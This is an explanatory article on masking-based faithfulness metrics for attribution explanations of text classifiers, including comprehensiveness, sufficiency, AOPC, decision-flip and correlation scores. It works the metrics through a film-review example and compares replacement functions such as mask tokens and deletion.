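# Choosing and reporting masking-based faithfulness metrics for explanations of text models

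## Faithfulness, and why researchers test it by masking words

Researchers use masking-based faithfulness metrics to score explanations of a text model's predictions. They take an explanation that ranks the words of an input by importance, hide the top-ranked words, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour. The practice developed around text classifiers, and researchers ran most of the controlled experiments on it between 2020 and 2024, with models about the size of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Papers from 2026 still use the test, now also on large language models.

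### A classifier and an attribution

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For "The beautiful images and solemn words", a fragment of a favourable review, the model puts the probability of "positive" at 99.1%.

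One way to explain that number is with a feature attribution, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as a unit) a score for its contribution to this prediction. For the fragment, the words ranked most important are "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of input feature xᵢ to the prediction F(x), measured against a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. The definition needs a baseline because blaming a cause always involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

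The procedure that produces the scores is the explanation method. Four come up constantly:

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, runs the model on many copies of the input with random words missing and fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.
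- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores a token by the average change in the model's expected output when that token becomes known, over every order in which the tokens could become known. This average is the Shapley value of cooperative game theory.
- Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up how steeply the output responds to each token along the way. Crothers and colleagues used it for the film review.
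- Attention weights are numbers inside the model, the shares in which it mixes the representations of different tokens. Some researchers read them directly as importance scores.

These methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings (reported in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, since each has to define, for instance, what it means for a word to be absent. Anyone with two conflicting rankings of the same six words needs a way to tell which better describes the model.

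### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish the two because many papers on natural language processing (NLP) had conflated them. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) give an extreme example of each in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could use it. A list of the words that people say they would rely on themselves would be entirely plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

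So "beautiful" seems a sensible word to put first, but that is no evidence that the attribution is right. An attribution with "The" at the top could be right even though it looks odd. Lyu and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may really rely on function words because of some accident in its training data.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

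Accuracy concerns a model's answers, and an accurate model can have a faithful explanation that looks absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. The training data make that explanation credible, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was valuable because it was implausible and, as far as anyone could check, faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness tests not to use correct labels, because explanations should be as faithful for wrong predictions as for right ones.

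"Interpretability" causes more confusion, because writers use it for both explanations and models. Sarpong and Commey reserve it for models, and define it as how well a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. By this definition, a short decision list is interpretable even if nobody has produced an attribution for it. Some developers now train models to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build conditions for faithful explanation into the training of an eight-billion-parameter language model. They argue that when an explanation method is applied only after training, nothing in the training has made its explanations a valid guide to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim, and putting the explanations from such models through the same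 tests as any others.

### Why there is no answer key

An attribution for a neural network usually cannot be checked against a correct one, because none is available. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) present *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. They treat agreement with those marks as a measure of plausibility, propose separate metrics for faithfulness, and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

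Lyu and colleagues found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the field; researchers tend to define it through whatever metric they use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, attributes this to the fact that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every metric is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and conclusions can change with the task and the model.

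There are exceptions, all of them artificial. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write down a linear model with four inputs that are each 0 or 1:

f(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

When all four inputs are 1, the output is 1.0 and the true attribution is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4). *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan et al., 2022) suggests using linear regression to provide such ground truth for testing the metrics themselves.

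Lyu and colleagues describe another test, which plants a cue in real text. The experimenter shuffles the labels of a set of reviews so that the wording no longer predicts them, then changes every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. A model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so a faithful attribution must point to them. Lyu and colleagues regard such tests as sanity checks. Failing one counts against a method, but a method that passes may still mislead on an ordinary model trained without planted cues.

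### The masking argument

Masking can test explanations of any model without knowing the correct explanation in advance. Masking a token means deleting it from the input or replacing it with something uninformative. DeYoung and colleagues reason that a model should be less confident in its prediction once the passages that supported it are removed. Likewise, removing a token that an attribution ranks near the bottom should make little difference. Judging faithfulness from these effects requires three premises.

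Masking-based metrics assume that *if a token mattered to the prediction, removing it changes the output*. This intuitive assumption stipulates what "mattered" means. Lyu and colleagues consider it the most fundamental assumption of the approach, because it treats one explanation method, leave-one-out, as the truth and grades the others against it. Leave-one-out scores a token by how much the output changes when only that token is removed. Someone who thinks a model's reasoning is the computation it actually performed, regardless of what it would have done on another input, has no reason to accept this standard.

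Masking tests assume that the change in a model's output is due to the information that was lost, which is not always true. Crothers and colleagues masked a film review one word at a time, in order of importance, by replacing each word with the model's token for unknown words. The probability of "positive" fell from 99.1% to 97.6% when they masked "beautiful", to 96.4% when they masked "images" and to 71.7% when they masked "solemn". It then rose to 86.0% when they masked "The", and to 94.8% when they masked "and", which left "words" as the only readable word. That word alone doesn't justify such confidence that the review is positive, so some of the change must come from the way this model handles inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same worry about altered images in 2017. They reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated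 errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

*Tokens contribute separately.* An attribution has one number per token, so it can describe a model fully only if each token's contribution is the same whatever the other tokens are doing. Lundberg and Lee's definition of an additive attribution makes this explicit. The explanation is a linear function

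g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

in which z′ᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is its score. The linear model above has exactly this form. Two other toy models from Edin and colleagues do not:

f₃(x) = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄(x) = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

When all four inputs are present, removing x₁ doesn't change the output of f₃, because x₂ alone has the same effect. Removing x₂ as well lowers the output by 0.7. In f₄, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.7, and then removing x₂ changes nothing. With an all-zero baseline, the Shapley values are the same for both models: 0.35 for each of x₁ and x₂, and 0.15 for each of x₃ and x₄. The two models therefore have identical attributions but respond to masking in opposite ways. Such interactions are common in real text. For example, in the review "This movie is great. I love it.", from Lyu and colleagues'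 survey, either "great" or "love" might be enough for a positive verdict.

Crothers and colleagues conclude that what these tests measure needs a more modest name, and propose "sensitivity to iterative masking". This name describes the procedure accurately. Whether the sensitivity is also evidence of faithfulness depends on how well the three premises hold for the model and text being tested.

### Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions

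Masking is one of several families of faithfulness tests. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests in use by 2020 and traced them to three assumptions about what a reasoning process is.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. It also implies that an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a set of rules, is unfaithful wherever its predictions differ from the model's. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through different steps.

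The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes matching decisions on two similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. A faithful method should therefore give similar explanations for matching decisions on such inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg place a well-known dispute over attention under this assumption. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", for which a recurrent network had put high attention on "waste". They changed the attention weights to favour "was", kept the rest of the network the same, and got effectively the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on one's definition of explanation and that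 a proper test has to consider the whole model. Their own experiments trained rival models to imitate the original with different attention, which brings the argument back to the model assumption.

Masking tests rest on the *linearity assumption* that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent. This restates the separateness premise. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse the assumption, but they list it because researchers who use heat maps over words rely on it, usually without saying so.

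It is easy to prove a method unfaithful because none of the assumptions always holds. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so anyone who searches long enough will find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that repeatedly refuting methods this way was unproductive. They called for measuring faithfulness in degrees, with criteria for when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree might vary across models, tasks, or regions of inputs within a single task.

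### Three comparisons

When researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, they want to compare scores, most often those of different explanation methods on the same model. For example, *DMDIntel* (2026) proposes a new attribution method for large language models. To compare it with competing methods, the paper masks the tokens that each method ranks highest and measures how much the model's accuracy and confidence fall. The new method comes first or second for every model family and dataset tested.

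Other studies compare several models by applying the same explanation method to each. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) masks between 5% and 30% of the input features in a standard transformer and in a modified design. It finds larger drops in the modified design and interprets them as stronger faithfulness. Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compare models by a masking score.

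The remaining comparison is between tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. To show this with masking scores, a researcher has to compare scores across datasets, and usually across trained models.

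## The main metrics and how each is computed

Researchers have several ways of turning the effects of masking into a score, and papers often use one name for different calculations. The film-review fragment from Crothers and colleagues is short enough to work out most of the scores by hand. Besides replacing its words with the unknown-word token, they ran the same test by deleting them. The model gave these probabilities of "positive":

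| Words hidden | Replaced by unknown-word token | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 94.8% | 94.6% |

In the formulas below, x is the full input, n is its number of tokens, Tₖ is the set of the k top-ranked tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for x. This class stays fixed when tokens are masked. For example, if the model classifies a full review as positive, p is the probability of "positive" even for a masked version that the model classifies as negative.

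### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers use comprehensiveness to find out whether the model needed the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency to find out whether those tokens would have been enough by themselves. DeYoung and colleagues gave the standard definitions in ERASER:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without Tₖ)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(Tₖ alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For the fragment, with the unknown-word token as the replacement, comprehensiveness is 0.991 − 0.976 = 0.015 when k is 1 and 0.274 when k is 3. Computing sufficiency requires running the model again on different inputs, starting with "beautiful" alone.

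Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after losing the tokens that supposedly drove its prediction. Negative sufficiency means the model is more confident when given a few extracted tokens than when given the whole text. This is usually read as an excellent score, but it may only mean that the model behaves oddly on fragments. DeYoung and colleagues got an average sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, using a model that performed poorly on the task.

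The possible range depends on the model's original confidence. If p(x) = c, both scores lie between c − 1 and c, so a model that is only 55% sure of its answer can't produce a comprehensiveness above 0.55. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, work out these ranges and point to a trade-off. High original confidence leaves more room for a good comprehensiveness score and less for a good sufficiency score. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness removes the original confidence altogether:

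comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(Tₖ alone) − p(x without Tₖ)

This difference always lies between −1 and 1.

DeYoung and colleagues set k separately for each dataset, to the average length of the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, note that this method can't be used when a dataset has no such annotations, and that scores can't be compared across datasets when k varies between them.

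### AOPC

Averaging over several values of k avoids relying on a single one. DeYoung and colleagues borrowed the idea from image classification, where Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had ranked the regions of a picture by importance and destroyed them one after another. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the class score along the way:

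AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without Tₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

L is the number of masking steps. Ranking the tokens with the largest effect first makes the probability fall early, which raises every later term of the sum.

AOPC measures how quickly the predicted class's probability falls as tokens are masked in ranked order. Some authors report the area under the curve, which is the average remaining probability. It carries the same information, but lower values are better. For the five masked versions of the fragment, the average remaining probability is 0.893. Subtracting this from the original probability of 0.991 gives the AOPC of 0.098.

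The term for k = 0 is always zero, because nothing is missing yet, but the formula counts it in the divisor. Other authors leave it out and divide by L. For the fragment, the five drops under masking are 0.015, 0.027, 0.274, 0.131 and 0.043. Their sum is 0.490, so the score is 0.098 when divided by five and 0.082 when divided by six. Under deletion the drops sum to 0.237, and the scores are 0.047 and 0.040 respectively. The divisor does not change how two explanations of the same input rank, because it scales both scores equally. The choice matters when comparing scores from different papers, especially when there are few steps.

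The choice of steps to average matters more. DeYoung and colleagues use five bins, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so four of the five measurements concern the top fifth of the ranking. Edin and colleagues mask one token at a time until none are left and divide by n, which gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. Their last step, with the input completely masked, is the same for every ranking, so it affects the score but provides no information about the explanation. Crothers and colleagues' example stops with one word still visible. Masking that word would add a sixth step, which could put the fragment's average anywhere from about 0.08 to about 0.16 even if the class stayed positive.

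Percentages also need a rounding rule when texts are short. In e-SNLI, one of the ERASER datasets, the average input has 16 tokens, so the 1% and 5% bins both contain less than one token. For the six-word fragment, rounding up means hiding one, one, one, two and three words, for an average drop of 0.069, while rounding down means hiding none, none, none, one and three, for an average of 0.058. DeYoung and colleagues' formula divides the sum of the drops by six instead of five, which lowers these averages to 0.058 and 0.048. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* uses the same bins and divides by five. The same explanation of the same prediction can therefore have a comprehensiveness of 0.048, 0.058, 0.069 or, with token-by-token masking over five steps, 0.098.

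Because AOPC is an average, it does not show how the probability changes from step to step. Under masking, more than half of the total drop comes from the third step, when "solemn" is removed, and the probability then rises for two steps. A smooth fall from 0.991 could produce the same average of 0.098. AOPC also uses only the order of the tokens in an attribution, so an explanation that gives "beautiful" 90% of the credit gets the same AOPC as one that gives it 30%, provided the ranking is the same.

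### Other scores called comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Sufficiency has the most variants. Hsia and colleagues reverse its sign, so higher is better and the range is −c to 1 − c. They explain the change, but a reader who sees only a results table could mistake their worst score for the best. Edin and colleagues keep "lower is better" and compute sufficiency as AOPC with the lowest-ranked tokens masked first. In their linear model from the previous section, the true attribution is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4). Masking from the top gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. Masking from the bottom gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, so sufficiency is 0.50.

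The reverse-order version is similar to DeYoung and colleagues' definition. Hiding the lowest-ranked tokens leaves the top-ranked ones, so both run the model on the same kind of input, but they differ in how many tokens they keep. DeYoung and colleagues never keep more than half of the text and usually keep a fifth or less. Edin and colleagues average over every length, including inputs that lack only one or two unimportant tokens and hardly differ from the original. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, starts with an empty baseline and adds features back from the top of the ranking.

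Recent papers on language models have introduced further differences:

- *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. With rounding up and division by five, the fragment's comprehensiveness would be 0.123 on these bins, against 0.069 on the original ones.
- *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) measures drops in the logarithm of the probability. It hides between one and five tokens in short texts and between 1% and 5% of tokens in long ones. A logarithmic drop has no upper limit, and a fall from 1% to 0.01% counts as much as a fall from 100% to 1%.
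- *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop by the original probability. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 then scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.
- *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has no class probability to work with. It checks whether the model's new output still supports the original sentence, and reports the level of support instead of the drop. Good explanations therefore have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the reverse of the usual directions.

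Published scores for the same dataset can therefore differ a good deal. For LIME on ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and Hsia and colleagues report 0.38. DeYoung and colleagues average over their bins, while Hsia and colleagues hide only the top 10% of tokens. The two groups also used different models, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from the formula. Each score is easier to interpret against the same paper's random baseline, which is 0.058 for DeYoung and colleagues (averaged over ten runs) and 0.01 for Hsia and colleagues. LIME clearly beats chance in both set-ups.

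### Decision-flip scores

Decision-flip scores record only whether the predicted class changes, not how much its probability changes. The simplest version, *most informative token*, comes from *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021). An explanation scores 1 if removing its top-ranked token changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise. The average over a dataset is the share of predictions that change when that token is removed, and higher is better.

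The *fraction of tokens* score measures how far down the ranking one has to go before the class changes:

fraction of tokens = (smallest k for which the class changes) / n

A lower score is better, and the score is 1 if the class never changes. Chan and colleagues trace this metric to Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), which set attention weights to zero inside the model and left the words in place. Later authors remove the words themselves. Crothers and colleagues report *fidelity*, which is one minus the average fraction, so higher is better.

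The fragment gets the worst possible score on all of these metrics. Its predicted class stays positive throughout, so the most-informative-token score is 0, the fraction of tokens is 1 and its contribution to fidelity is 0. Masking and deletion give the same scores, although AOPC is twice as high for masking. A ranking that put "and" first and never changed the probability would also get these scores. The metrics don't capture the 27-point drop because the probability stays above 50%, the threshold at which a two-class model changes its prediction.

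A fraction of 1 can also mean that the class changed at the last token. More often, an average mixes inputs that flip early with inputs that never flip. On SST-2, the set of film-review sentences that includes the fragment, Crothers and colleagues report a fidelity of 49.1% for BERT, which corresponds to an average fraction of 0.509. They also report that 35% of inputs never changed class. If both figures describe the same inputs, the rest flipped after about a quarter of their tokens on average. A reader who saw only the 0.509 might think a typical prediction changes once half the tokens are masked, though few predictions may behave that way.

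Chan and colleagues point out that the result also depends on which class the model predicts for an empty text. If that is the class it predicted originally, masking is less likely to flip the prediction, however good the explanation's ranking is.

Text length also affects the fraction. The best possible score for a text of n words is 1/n, which is 0.17 for six words and 0.005 for 200. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore report one result as a token count. On MIMIC, a set of clinical records, their method of adjusting attention cut the average number of tokens needed for a flip from 220 to 44. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still lists both decision-flip scores among the standard tests.

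### Correlation and monotonicity

All the scores so far depend only on how an attribution orders the tokens. Correlation scores also use the sizes of its numbers. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe the usual procedure, which they built into a software toolkit called AI Explainability 360. They replace the most important feature with an uninformative value, record the probability, put the feature back, and do the same with the next one. The score is

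correlation = −ρ(a, q)

where a is the list of attribution scores, q is the list of probabilities with each feature missing in turn, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. The minus sign is there because the more important a feature is, the lower the probability should be without it. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

This correlation measures whether tokens with larger scores have larger effects when each is removed alone. It effectively compares the attribution with leave-one-out, so it handles redundancy poorly. In Edin and colleagues' model f₃, where every input has a substitute, removing any one input leaves the output at 1.0. The list q is then constant and the correlation is undefined, however good the attribution is. Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of either the scores or the effects. Multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves it unchanged, and drops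 of a thousandth of a percentage point give the same correlation as drops of ten points if they have the same pattern.

Chan and colleagues include this metric in their comparison, but their description doesn't match their formula. They describe removing the most important token continuously, which suggests that the removals accumulate. Their formula removes each token separately, as Arya and colleagues do, so anyone who reimplemented the metric from the description would compute something different.

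Several related metrics have similar names. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) distinguishes "faithfulness estimation", which correlates the drop with the attribution of individual features, from "faithfulness correlation", which removes groups of features and correlates the drop with the sum of their attributions. In its online catalogue of explanation metrics, DFKI (the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence) groups both with *infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the actual change, so unlike the two correlations, it penalises an attribution whose values are ten times too large. But *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) uses "infidelity" for a test that drops the most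 important tokens first, which is closer to a decision-flip score.

Monotonicity is meant to show whether each additional piece of evidence raises the model's confidence. Arya and colleagues start from an uninformative input and add the features with positive scores in increasing order of importance, so the strongest evidence arrives last. If the features contribute independently, the probability should rise at every step. Chan and colleagues turn this check into a correlation:

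monotonicity = ρ(a, r)

Here *a* is the list of attribution scores from highest to lowest, and *r* is the list of probabilities with no tokens removed, then with the top token removed, then the top two, and so on until one token remains. Higher scores are better, and the range is again −1 to 1.

The two versions of monotonicity give different results for the fragment. From the bottom of the masking column to the top, the probability falls from 94.8% to 86.0% and 71.7%, then rises to 96.4%, 97.6% and 99.1%. If all six words have positive scores, this sequence fails Arya and colleagues' check, as does the deletion sequence. If we assume, for illustration, that the attribution scores are evenly spaced (6 for "beautiful", 5 for "images" and so on down to 1), Chan and colleagues' version gives 0.41 with masking and 0.58 with deletion. AOPC, by contrast, is higher with masking (0.098) than with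 deletion (0.047). The two metrics differ in this way because masking produces larger drops and also a larger rebound.

### How many model runs each needs

Almost all the computing time goes into forward passes, each of which runs the model on one input. Chan and colleagues counted them on SST, whose sentences average about 20 tokens, and on IMDB, whose film reviews average 193. The counts exclude the original prediction and the computation needed to produce the attribution. In the table, c is again the model's original confidence. The row for token-by-token AOPC is calculated from the average lengths, because that score needs one run per token.

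| Metric | Better | Range for one input | Runs for n tokens | Average on SST | Average on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, five bins | higher | c − 1 to c | at most 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency, five bins | lower | c − 1 to c | at most 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AOPC, token by token, top first | higher | c − 1 to c | n | 20.3 | 193.1 |
| Most informative token | higher | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
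| Fraction of tokens | lower | 1/n to 1 | 1 to n | 9.3 | 78.7 |
| Correlation | higher | −1 to 1 | n | 20.3 | 193.1 |
| Monotonicity | higher | −1 to 1 | n | 20.3 | 193.1 |

The ranges for the first two rows apply when the metric is divided by the number of bins. Fidelity is one minus the fraction of tokens, so both take the same number of runs. That number is hard to predict because masking stops as soon as the class changes, and an input whose class never changes needs all n runs.

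The five-bin scores need the same number of model runs for a sentence as for a long document, which is a practical reason for their popularity. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* limits masking in long texts to between 1% and 5% of tokens, partly to keep the number of runs on large language models manageable.

### Opposite verdicts on the same explanations

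The metrics measure different things, so the best explanation can depend on the metric. Chan and colleagues compared attributions from four explanation methods for a small neural network that classifies film reviews. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's attribution was the best of the four by the fraction of tokens and the worst by sufficiency, while the reverse was true of leave-one-out's.

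A disagreement like this could be put down to odd behaviour on broken sentences. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that it can arise without any. They construct a model with four inputs in which adding an input never lowers the output, so nothing like the rebound in the fragment can occur. Scaled so that the full input has a probability of 1, their three attributions score as follows when k is 2:

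| Attribution | Top two inputs | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| (0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15) | 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Sufficiency favours the attribution that ranks inputs 2 and 3 highest, and comprehensiveness favours the one that ranks 3 and 4 highest. The remaining attribution comes last on both, even though its four values are exactly the drops in probability from removing each input alone, so it would have a correlation of 1 and an infidelity of zero. Removing input 1 lowers the probability by 0.60 because the other inputs contribute much less without it, but inputs 1 and 2 alone give a probability of only 0.05.

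## What replaces a removed word, and how it affects the score

All masking metrics depend on a replacement function, the rule for what replaces a masked token. For the film-review fragment, Crothers and colleagues changed only this rule and got an AOPC twice as high when they substituted the unknown-word token as when they deleted the words.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, call an input out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution used to train the model. For a model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task, the relevant distribution is that of the fine-tuning data. Masked text is nearly always out-of-distribution in this sense. People don't write unknown-word tokens in film reviews, so a classifier fine-tuned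 on reviews has had no chance to learn what several such tokens in a row should mean.

The main objection to masking metrics is that whatever replaces a removed word may make the text strange, and the output may change for that reason rather than because the model has lost information. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection for image classifiers in 2019, and many authors have since raised it for text.

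Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, the cause of the change is unambiguous. The researcher replaced some tokens, and that changed the output. One can ask how the model would have responded if its training data had included such inputs, but that would be a different model, and its response wouldn't explain this one.

Hase and colleagues still think out-of-distribution inputs are a problem, for another reason. They suggest that when an explanation is said to identify the "important" words, people expect it to show what the model has learned from its data to treat as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, the model's output also depends on factors unrelated to the data, such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the model prior, the tendencies that come from the model's design and training settings. They call explanations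 that rely on these outputs "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. They apply the same argument to the metrics.

One example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the researcher replaces the word with the mask token. The masked input is therefore always a lone mask token, and every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for that token. The dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, so the model can't have learned its output for that token from the training data.

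The model's output for the mask token can change a word's score substantially. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 98% probability of being positive, "dreadful" a 98% probability of being negative, and the mask token an 80% probability of being positive. Comprehensiveness is then 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 for "superb" and 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 for "dreadful". A model trained with another seed might give the mask token a 20% probability of being positive, which would swap the two scores even though both models have learned the same thing about both words.

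A score that depends on the model's seed is acceptable if the goal is only to describe how that particular model responds to masked text, since the seed helped determine the model. But people rarely want to know this, because users don't send masked reviews to a classifier.

### Five replacement functions compared

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement functions. If a researcher removes "beautiful" from "The beautiful images and solemn words", the model receives the following:

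| Replacement function | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Mask token | Six tokens, with the mask token in place of "beautiful" |
| Attention mask | All six words, but the other tokens can't draw on "beautiful" |
| Deletion ("slice out") | "The images and solemn words" |
| Zero vector | Six tokens, with zeros in place of the numbers that represent "beautiful" |
| Marginalisation | Several complete sentences in which a language model has filled the gap |

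The attention mask sets attention to the hidden token to zero and rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to one. Unlike deletion, it leaves the positions of the remaining words unchanged. Marginalisation averages the classifier's outputs over versions of the text with the removed word filled in, giving more weight to more likely fillings. Hase and colleagues used ten fillings per text, which made this method more than ten times slower than the others. Some methods, such as soft masking, hide a token only partly.

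For the comparison, the researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT trained longer and with better tuning) on two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI, using ten random seeds for each combination. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. The same words were missing under every replacement function, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each kind of input was to the model.

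The mask token and the attention mask did best. The better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT on SNLI, 2.42 for BERT on SST-2, 4.72 for RoBERTa on SST-2 and 5.48 for RoBERTa on SNLI. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points behind the best function, which is surprising because it is the only one of the five that gives the classifier ordinary sentences.

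The comparison was not quite even, though, because the researchers used only one mask per text for marginalisation, because of the computation required. For the other four functions, they drew ten random masks per text and took the majority prediction. Most words are visible under at least one of the ten masks, so the vote may account for part of the gap. The words a language model fills in can also add evidence of their own. For example, it could complete "The ___ images" with "ugly". Deletion removes information about the length of the text and the position of the remaining words, so some of its lower accuracy may come from that loss and not from the strangeness of the resulting text.

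Hase and colleagues removed tokens at random, so the extra damage from zero vectors or deletion occurs even when the ranking is uninformative. A researcher who uses zero vectors will therefore tend to report higher comprehensiveness than one who uses mask tokens, whether the explanation is good or bad. A random baseline is useful only if it is computed with the same replacement function as the score.

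For models without special training, Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token or the attention mask. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) prefers the unknown-word token to both deletion and the mask token. It argues that deletion disturbs the attention between the remaining words more, and that the mask token makes the scores too low because BERT-like models learn to fill it with words that fit the context. For instance, a model given "what a waste of ___" can probably predict "time", so masking "time" hides very little. But Hase and colleagues did not test the unknown-word token, and it produced both the larger drop and the larger rebound in the film-review fragment, which is a reason for caution.

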